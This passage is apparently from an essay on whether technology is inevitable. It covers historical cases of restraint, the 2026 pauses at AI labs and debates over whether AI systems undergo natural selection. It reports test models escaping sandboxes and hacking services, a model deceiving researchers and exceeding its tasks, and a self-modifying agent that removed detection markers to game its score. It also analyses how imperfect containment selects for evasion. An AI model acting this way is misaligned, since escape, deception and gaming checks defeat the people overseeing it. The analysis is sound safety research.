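Even if every premise holds, a writer could draw three different conclusions: that a capability will arrive, that it will arrive at a certain time, or that it will take a certain form. Barnett and colleagues claim versions of all three when they write of the same technologies appearing in the same order and in the same way.

The argument best supports the claim that a technology will be developed. When a technology promises a large and visible advantage, and many rivals could develop it, at least one probably will unless they find a way to restrain one another. Bostrom's conjecture goes further, but he acknowledges that it could be false. Some capabilities may be physically possible yet too difficult to reach even with endless effort, and people may never develop others. The conjecture also sets no deadline, so if people still lack some capability in a thousand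 years, a defender can say that they need more time. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it.

The timing of a technology is more open to influence. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, became available only around 2020. Dafoe describes a similar window for breakthroughs in AI. Researchers had some of the important ideas about neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and once any doctoral student can afford the experiments, somebody is likely to succeed soon. This suggests that one laboratory's refusal would cause only a short delay. But the price of computing depends on how much people invest in chips and data centres, so their decisions can also change when the window opens. Drago argues that several decisions made AI arrive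 sooner, including Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

The Mechanize essay concedes that delay may be possible. It describes a choice between hastening automation and waiting for others, which would make no sense if the date were fixed. Dafoe uses the seat belt to show why dates matter. People could have invented it before the car, and drivers would then have had it from the start. He warns that such planning is difficult because it requires finding two viable technological routes and predicting where each leads. If the next viable step were easy to see, investors would probably already be paying for it.

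The argument is weakest at explaining what form a technology takes. Hall and Héroult found the same process because there were few good chemical alternatives, but engineers have often had more options. In their early nuclear power stations, the Americans cooled reactors with ordinary water, the British used carbon dioxide and the Canadians used heavy water, and all three designs produced electricity. Ordinary water later became the most common choice, but the economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this owed much to the US Navy's early investment in submarine reactors. Dafoe is more sceptical of such claims and suspects that the cheaper technology would usually have won anyway.

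Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to outcompete AI that assists people. They compare a cleaner who has a vacuum with a robot that cleans alone, and argue that a firm could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without employing anyone. Drago thinks AI that assists people could remain competitive for a long time, especially if it learns from its users' local knowledge, though he admits he cannot guarantee this. The cleaning example is a good reason to expect demand for autonomous robots if they become cheap and reliable, but it doesn't show who will own them or how the gains will be shared. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

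These open details could determine whether automation is good for people. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that technology strongly shapes societies but says the Mechanize essay offers no real argument that the automated world will be good. Earlier in 2025, in a passage Drago quotes, Barnett estimated a roughly one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within twenty years. He and his co-founders expect people to live on investments and redistributed wealth instead, which would depend on laws and ownership.

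How freely people can choose these details depends on how much each choice reduces productivity. If a robot with a reliable off switch cleans as many rooms as one without, a government can require the switch and its firms will lose almost nothing. If the switch halved the number of rooms cleaned, firms in countries without the rule could undercut that government's firms, and the government would face the same competitive pressure over the switch as over the robot itself.

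## Technologies that were refused, delayed or redirected

Governments, firms and scientists have sometimes held back a technology that somebody could have gained from. How strongly such cases count against the idea that technological development is inevitable depends on how large an advantage people gave up, who enforced the restraint, how long it lasted, and whether they had a substitute.

### Biological weapons

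President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them. More than 180 states have joined.

The United States gave up less than it might seem when Nixon renounced biological weapons. These weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, and the country still had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some scientists also warned that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so ending that research arguably protected an American advantage.

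The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union took advantage of this. In the early 1970s it began expanding its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The American government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

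As the argument from competition predicts, the Soviet Union broke a promise that nobody could check. But the United States did not restart its own offensive programme even after publicly raising its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, probably because a nuclear power loses little by going without germ weapons.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, researchers in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning to produce a child, including Britain in 2001. The United States has no federal ban, and the UN General Assembly's 2005 declaration against human cloning, adopted by 84 votes to 34, is not binding. Even so, nobody has presented credible evidence of a cloned child in the almost thirty years since Dolly was announced.

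Technical difficulty partly explains why no one is known to have cloned a human. When researchers in Shanghai reported in 2018 the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep, they had implanted 79 embryos in 21 females to obtain two surviving infants. A clinic that tried this with women could expect many failed pregnancies. Demand is also weak, because most infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation or donated eggs and sperm.

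Scientific disapproval alone would probably not have been enough. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but only after the girls were born.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a partial cut in CFCs, and they later strengthened it to require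 a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and countries have eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. A country that refused to join could lose markets, so competitive pressure favoured restraint.

Substitutes made it much easier to phase out CFCs, but they were partly a result of the effort to restrict them. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it as a treaty became more likely. One group of replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

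Some producers broke the ban. Emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 began rising after 2012, and researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Monitoring stations in other countries could detect the gas in the air, whereas a secret germ laboratory may go undetected until a pathogen escapes.

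### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved a pest-resistant maize called MON 810 in 1998 and then approved no new genetically modified crops until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. Approvals resumed, but European farmers still planted very little. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban cultivation, and 17 of the 28 did. By 2019 farmers worldwide were growing about 190 million hectares of genetically modified crops, of which the EU had about 0.1 million, nearly all in Spain.

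European farmers gave up a moderate advantage by forgoing genetically modified crops. In a 2014 review of 147 studies, the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that these crops had on average raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers would probably have gained less. EU subsidies also protected them from some of the competition.

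Europe has been much firmer in refusing to grow genetically modified crops than in refusing to use them. It imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed its animals. It is also becoming more permissive about newer methods. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants. Still, farming on two rich continents has differed in this way for more than a quarter of a century, which is hard to reconcile with the view that everyone ends up with the same technology in the same form.

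### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made large numbers of them. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then gave them up. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, guns had proved superior to swords by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese did without guns for more than 200 years, until an American fleet arrived. The reviewer called this the only time in history that anyone had turned back the clock.

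Historians of Japan seriously doubt that the country gave up guns. Enomoto, writing about Japanese gun control, reports that most accounts in English rely heavily on Perrin, whose argument Japanese historians have dismissed. David Howell's "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) describes how farmers used guns to protect their crops from wild animals. Japan's rulers restricted who could make and own firearms rather than abandoning them.

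Even if Perrin were right, Japan's rulers would have given up little. After ending a long period of civil war, the Tokugawa government limited contact with other countries, so it had no armed rival to keep up with for most of its rule. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed Perrin's book but could not see how these events proved its wider claim that a society can prosper without economic growth. Japan's experience is better evidence that weapons improve slowly in peacetime.

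### Comparing the cases

The judgements of advantage in this table are rough, and the last row describes Perrin's disputed account.

| Case | Advantage given up | Who enforced the restraint | How long it lasted | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Governments, without inspectors | Since 1975, with a Soviet breach until about 1992 | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
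| Human reproductive cloning | Small | National laws and scientific disapproval | Since 1997 | In vitro fertilisation and donors |
| CFCs | Small once alternatives existed | Governments, with trade restrictions | Since 1989, with some cheating | Other gases |
| Growing modified crops in the EU | Moderate | The EU and its members | Since 1998, but only partial | Ordinary crops and imported feed |
| Firearms in Japan | Small in peacetime | The Tokugawa government | About 200 years | Swords, and the absence of war |

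In none of these cases did people give up a decisive advantage for which they had no substitute. The cases are therefore little evidence against the narrower claim by Barnett and colleagues, that nobody can prevent technologies offering overwhelming advantages, but they do count against the broader claim that people end up with much the same technologies whatever they choose. The CFC case also shows the risk of judging a technology's advantage in hindsight, since CFCs looked much harder to replace before governments restricted them.

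The research group AI Impacts has been collecting a longer list of cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group looks for situations in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. A fertility doctor who refuses to attempt cloning for the child's sake would meet this strict definition, but Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons may not, because he had selfish reasons for it.

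A list of technologies that were refused, delayed or redirected can show what makes restraint easier, but not how often it works, because the list includes only successes. If people had seriously tried to restrain a hundred technologies and succeeded with ten, the list would be the same as if they had tried only twelve times, although the success rate would be 10 per cent instead of 83 per cent. Estimating that rate would require a list of attempts, including the many failures that now look like ordinary technological progress. People may also have abandoned some technologies so early that nobody remembers them as an option, and the list would miss those successes.

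### AI companies slow down in 2026

AI is a harder test, because many people expect it to bring a very large advantage. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a partial pause in response. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

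The stricter security that came with the pause caused significant costs and delays, and new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) compared the moment to a caution flag in a motor race, when every driver must slow down, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

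OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments during the pause, and fixed the flaws they found before training resumed on 1 October. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year but had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

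OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) relays reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

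Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, at most about seven weeks later than the cancelled model would have, and was more capable than the previous public version. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article in Russian, reports that it was OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "high" level for the ability to speed up AI development.

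### The calls to pace the frontier

Some people in the AI industry asked for a slower pace for everyone, a milder measure than a pause, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that most of the signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, and only want to avoid an extreme acceleration. He quotes a comparison with driving, in which pausing means braking and pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

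Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, adopted the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to help build its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

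Endorsing a slower pace does not bind anyone to it, and an agreement between rivals to slow down might break competition law. The Chinese version of a UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Companies that want a joint slowdown may therefore need the government's help, but President Trump was sceptical of the September calls for a slower pace, according to the same article. That month he did sign an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

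On 30 November Amodei then announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay.

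Six weeks is short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in his September essay could greatly reduce the danger. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks in a year would still make about as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which might also make a much longer delay hard for a company to accept.

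In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He instead proposes legislation that would include mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by trying to lead the industry on safety, Amodei's company, Anthropic, also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed an adjustable limit on how far AI may surpass people, but UA.News notes that they did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

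The companies may also have had commercial motives. An editor at the news site Semafor argued that slowing down suits the laboratories financially because each new model costs more to train. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not object to it, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they could control their own training runs and releases, at least for weeks at a time. For AI as a whole, these delays were brief. The companies imposed them on themselves, kept selling existing models, and gave up much less than they would have by abandoning the next generation. No government or group of rival companies had yet shown that it could control the pace of the whole field, although they had only just begun to try.

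### Changing the order of technologies

People can influence technology without stopping any of it if they can change which technologies arrive first. In "Differential Technology Development" (2022), Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg recommend influencing the relative timing of technologies so that those that reduce risks arrive before the dangers they address. Bostrom proposed a similar principle twenty years earlier.

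The 2022 paper distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as a better containment building does for a nuclear reactor. Defensive technologies protect people from the risky technology's effects, as a vaccine does against a germ weapon. Substitutes offer the same benefits at lower risk, as the gases that replaced CFCs did.

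A small change in timing can greatly reduce the risk from a dangerous technology, even if the technology still arrives. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fourteen, and that each unprotected year carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of disaster over those four years is about 19 per cent. If extra funding brings the defence forward by two years and caution delays the capability by one, only one unprotected year remains and the chance falls to 5 per cent.

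This approach needs much less power than a ban, because one government or foundation can pay for a defence without anyone else's consent. It is also compatible with Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability. For AI, slowing capabilities and speeding up safety work are closely connected. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety research takes time at each stage of development, even if AI systems do most of the research. Amodei's legislative proposal is similar in that, according to UA.News, developers would initially have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, with limited exceptions for safety work.

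The main difficulty is knowing which technologies reduce risk, because one tool can serve both attackers and defenders. In September, OpenAI's agents were testing the company's defences when they found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. An attacker with the same agents could have used the flaw to break in, but OpenAI reported it and Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions.

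## Whether AI systems are undergoing natural selection

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was directed selection, because people decided that this variant should not spread. Some researchers think such decisions will keep AI under human control. Others think that competition already determines much of what companies copy, or that AI systems will one day copy themselves without anyone's permission.

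Both groups accept that AI can meet Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones out of old ones, and some spread more widely than others because of their traits. The groups disagree about who or what does the selecting, and which traits selection favours.

### Hendrycks on selfish AI

In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

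Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends harm. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, for example, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. Hendrycks also thinks an AI system is often behaving selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed. This stretches the word, because a self-service till that replaces a cashier might then be selfish too.

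Hendrycks expects competition to select among AI systems. If one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent only not to get caught, the rival's agent has more ways to make money, so other firms may copy it. Firms can also save money by checking their agents' work less often. Building a considerate AI system does not solve the problem, since a less considerate one may outcompete it. He adds that evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and that many generations of AI could eventually fit into a few minutes.

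Whether the law-breaking agent spreads also depends on how often somebody catches it. Suppose firms' copying makes it 10 per cent more common each month relative to the law-abiding agent, but regulators find and shut down some of its copies. If they shut down 5 per cent a month, its relative numbers still grow by 4.5 per cent, because 1.10 × 0.95 is 1.045. If they shut down 10 per cent, its relative numbers shrink by 1 per cent, so a modest improvement in enforcement can reverse the direction of selection.

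Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent this kind of selection, and he recommends limits on what AI agents may do, so his first premise is a version of the argument from competition.

### Domesticated AI

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they use Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces to argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Their abstract, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), compares AI development to domestication. People choose which AI systems to copy and can select for docility and obedience. Even ruthless market competition need not favour selfish AI if customers want something else.

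In an article for Human Progress, Boudry argues that people controlled the process that led from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing with other language models in the wild. He adds that when a chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide, its maker hurries to correct it.

The unit of selection also matters. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes with approval the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that developers select model parameters, designs and training procedures, and that whole AI systems face no struggle to survive. This weakens the comparison between an AI system and an animal. It is less reassuring about the traits that developers select, since parameters can pass on a harmful habit as easily as a useful one.

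Domestication describes today's AI industry better than Hendrycks's account does, because companies can still withhold a model they dislike. But domestication can end. The review *Getting Back to Nature* notes that many domesticated animals and plants have returned to the wild, although domestication often leaves organisms less able to live without people. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that highly intelligent AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral", meaning it reproduced and competed without human supervision.

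### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on this danger in *PNAS*. They call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think current trends may soon produce such systems, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*.

The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. These correspond to directed and blind selection, and to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral. The two teams therefore agree on the main distinction but disagree about how easily AI could pass from one scenario to the other.

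Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that the history of farm animals offers much reassurance about controlling AI. People bred sheep for wool and cows for milk, which did not make the animals harder to contain, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it deceive people or escape. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing for The NESS (2026), similarly notes that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

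Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control, which is a good counterexample to the claim that greater ability always reduces human control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An AI agent that works on a company's computers has to get past error messages, missing files and locked folders, and developers favour agents that find ways round such obstacles. An agent selected for this skill may treat a security restriction as one more obstacle, even if it has no desire to dominate anybody.

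An evolving AI system could be dangerous without being intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates mammals. In the same release, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". An AI system could pass on what it had learned while operating, and it could design improvements rather than depending on chance mutations.

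Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, made this comparison mathematical. In their model, the environment is in one of two states in each generation, and each state rewards a different action. Individuals that take the wrong action leave no offspring. The first state occurs with probability p, and a fraction f of a lineage takes the action that suits it. In the long run a lineage grows fastest if f equals p. Any other lineage loses this much growth per generation, measured in natural logarithms:

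R = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

A plant's seeds might each suit either wet years or dry ones. If 80 per cent of years are wet but only half of a lineage's seeds suit wet years, R is about 0.193, and the lineage shrinks relative to the best lineage by an average of about 17.5 per cent a year.

The model has three ways of closing the gap:

- Darwinian evolution waits for better lineages to become common. If the best lineage starts with one plant for every million of the other, it needs about 72 years to draw level.
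- Lamarckian evolution lets individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. If each generation closed half the gap, the share of seeds that suit wet years would rise from 50 to about 76 per cent in three years.
- Agent-directed evolution also lets each individual make several variants of itself, test them and keep the best.

Lo and Zhao prove that the third method is the fastest and the first is the slowest, if learning is effective enough. Making more variants always helps, but on hard problems the benefit approaches a limit. Their result supports Steels's claim about speed. It doesn't show whether AI will escape human control, because a company can use the fastest method to reach a goal it has chosen.

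### Tierra, the Darwin Gödel Machine and computer viruses

Digital evolution can usefully be classified by who sets the criterion for success. Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is the clearest case of blind selection. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, let copying errors occur, and left the copies to compete for memory and processing time. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Ray had designed the environment and decided when to switch it off, but he had not specified what made a program good.

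In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI coding agent modifies its own code. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps the successful ones as possible parents. Its developers reported in 2025 that its score on one set of problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that people still determined which agents had offspring, because they chose the problems.

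Boudry is right about this, but a human criterion does not guarantee the result people want. The same researchers also asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that if an evaluation rewards the wrong behaviour, an agent that searches through more variants reaches that behaviour sooner, while its measured score keeps improving.

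Computer viruses evolve through a mixture of blind selection and human design. Once a programmer has released a virus, it spreads without anyone approving each copy, and the variants that antivirus software misses are the ones that spread. Some viruses also alter their own code as they spread, but these changes mostly disguise the program without changing what it can do. Programmers usually add any new abilities.

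Boudry finds the history of computer viruses reassuring because attackers and defenders have competed for decades without a true catastrophe. He expects feral AI to meet similar resistance, including from well-behaved AI systems that people would use to hunt it down. He may be right, although in 2017 a single self-spreading program, WannaCry, disrupted hospitals across England within a day. The precedent is also weaker for software that could improve its own abilities, since viruses have been improved only by human programmers.

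### Many breeders and unwanted traits

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can copy and modify them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, quoted by Boudry, argue that selection under these conditions "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour whichever version keeps people scrolling, and a criminal whichever gets past spam filters.

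Boudry answers that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without any central plan, and dog owners with different tastes produced both poodles and huskies. If a company breeds an AI system to be addictive, he thinks the harm comes from the company's desire for profit, as it did with cigarettes.

This is directed selection, as Boudry maintains, but directed selection can produce traits no one chose. Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers liked them, and many bulldogs now have trouble breathing.

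Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect with AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents 1,000 units of money each and put them in a market where each earned 100 units for answering an arithmetic problem. The agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

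In one version of the market, an agent paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An average starting agent would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds in either market, so selection was strong. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times for 25 rounds.

| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
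|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Wrong answers spread in the second market, though nobody wanted them, because prompts that discouraged writing saved money and this model calculates less accurately when it doesn't write out its working. One surviving prompt described the agent as "a silent calculator". The agents could not have planned this, since they had no memory and the researchers never told them about the charges.

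In the third version, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy still seemed to rise, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. The rewording may therefore explain part of the improvement in the market with fines, but it cannot explain the collapse in the market that charged for tokens, where accuracy fell.

Real customers would soon stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, but they would find it much harder to notice a careless summary of a long contract. Most companies also have a reason to use fewer tokens. The experiment is good evidence that a payment rule can change a trait that isn't part of the rule, but not that AI has escaped human selection, because the researchers wrote the payment rules and could have added a fine for errors.

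### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry published a shorter version of his criticisms in *PNAS* in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. He objected in part to their question about whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". The virus that caused COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled the development of AI throughout its history.

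Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that they had instead meant the comparison to show that stricter regulation could have limited the known routes by which animal diseases reach people. They also argued that breeding AI can go wrong even under human control. As AI systems become more complex, evaluators will not understand the mechanisms behind their behaviour, so they will have to judge the systems by the behaviour itself and can easily miss a rare failure.

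Testing can miss a rare failure that becomes frequent once a model is widely used. If a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks, an evaluator who gives it 10,000 test tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail this way about 100 times a day.

Boudry responded that breeders judged dogs by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is true, but a breeder who misjudges a puppy has only one bad dog, while a company that misjudges a model may run copies with the same fault for millions of customers at once.

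The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues believe that an AI system that can deceive people could use deception to gain other abilities, including the ability to reproduce. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive. Real deception, in his view, requires a feedback loop in which successful deceivers leave more copies, as when birds spare a moth whose wings look like eyes. He claims that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

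That is hard to reconcile with another of Boudry's arguments, that AI companies retrain deceptive models and select against deception in later releases. If companies do this, a model's chance of having successors does depend on whether it deceives its testers. The selection favours honest models, but also deceptive ones that the testers fail to catch. Boudry could reasonably answer that there have been few generations of models so far, and that this process is much too weak to produce a drive to survive.

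A disagreement about caution underlies these points. Müller and colleagues want governments to act on the most pessimistic expert opinion because the worst outcome would be the collapse of society. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores what is lost by giving up a technology, and he blames it for the opposition to nuclear power, which led countries to burn more fossil fuel. His objection is much stronger against broad restrictions on AI research than against a ban on releasing AI agents that reproduce by themselves, because few useful products need that ability. Boudry supports such a ban.

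### Containment that selects for escape

The April paper also argues that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving population will select for the ability to evade control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a self-copying program has a million ordinary copies and one copy of a variant. In each cycle, every copy makes 20 new ones and then stops running. A filter destroys 99 per cent of the ordinary program's new copies but only 50 per cent of the variant's. On average, each ordinary copy therefore leaves 0.2 successors and each copy of the variant leaves 10.

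| Cycle | Ordinary copies | Copies of the variant | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 100 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 86% |
| 5 | 320 | 100,000 | 99.7% |

The filter appears to work for three cycles, as the total number of copies falls by more than 99 per cent. Then the total starts to rise, and after seven cycles there are ten million copies of the variant. Without the filter, both kinds would have multiplied by 20, and the variant would have remained one in a million.

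An imperfect filter can still stop this. If it destroyed more than 95 per cent of the variant's copies, each copy would leave fewer than one successor on average, and the variant would eventually die out. Vaccination can end an outbreak without protecting everybody for the same reason. Szathmáry's institute therefore overstates the problem when it warns that control must be complete, although defenders do need to keep every variant below an average of one successor per copy, including variants they have never seen.

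The outcome also depends on how often new variants arise. The million ordinary copies would attempt about 25 million further copies before dying out. Defenders should expect two or three variants that can evade the filter if one attempt in ten million produces one, but probably none if the rate is one in a billion. Computers normally copy software exactly, so accidental variants are rare, but a program that rewrote itself could produce variants much more often.

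The calculation assumes that copies reproduce without any human choosing them, which Boudry disputes for today's AI. If a company decides which version to run next, a variant that slips past a filter spreads only if the company also decides to copy it. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate themselves entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models AI as an evolving population, acknowledges that in reality the organisations that develop and deploy AI may do much of the selecting.

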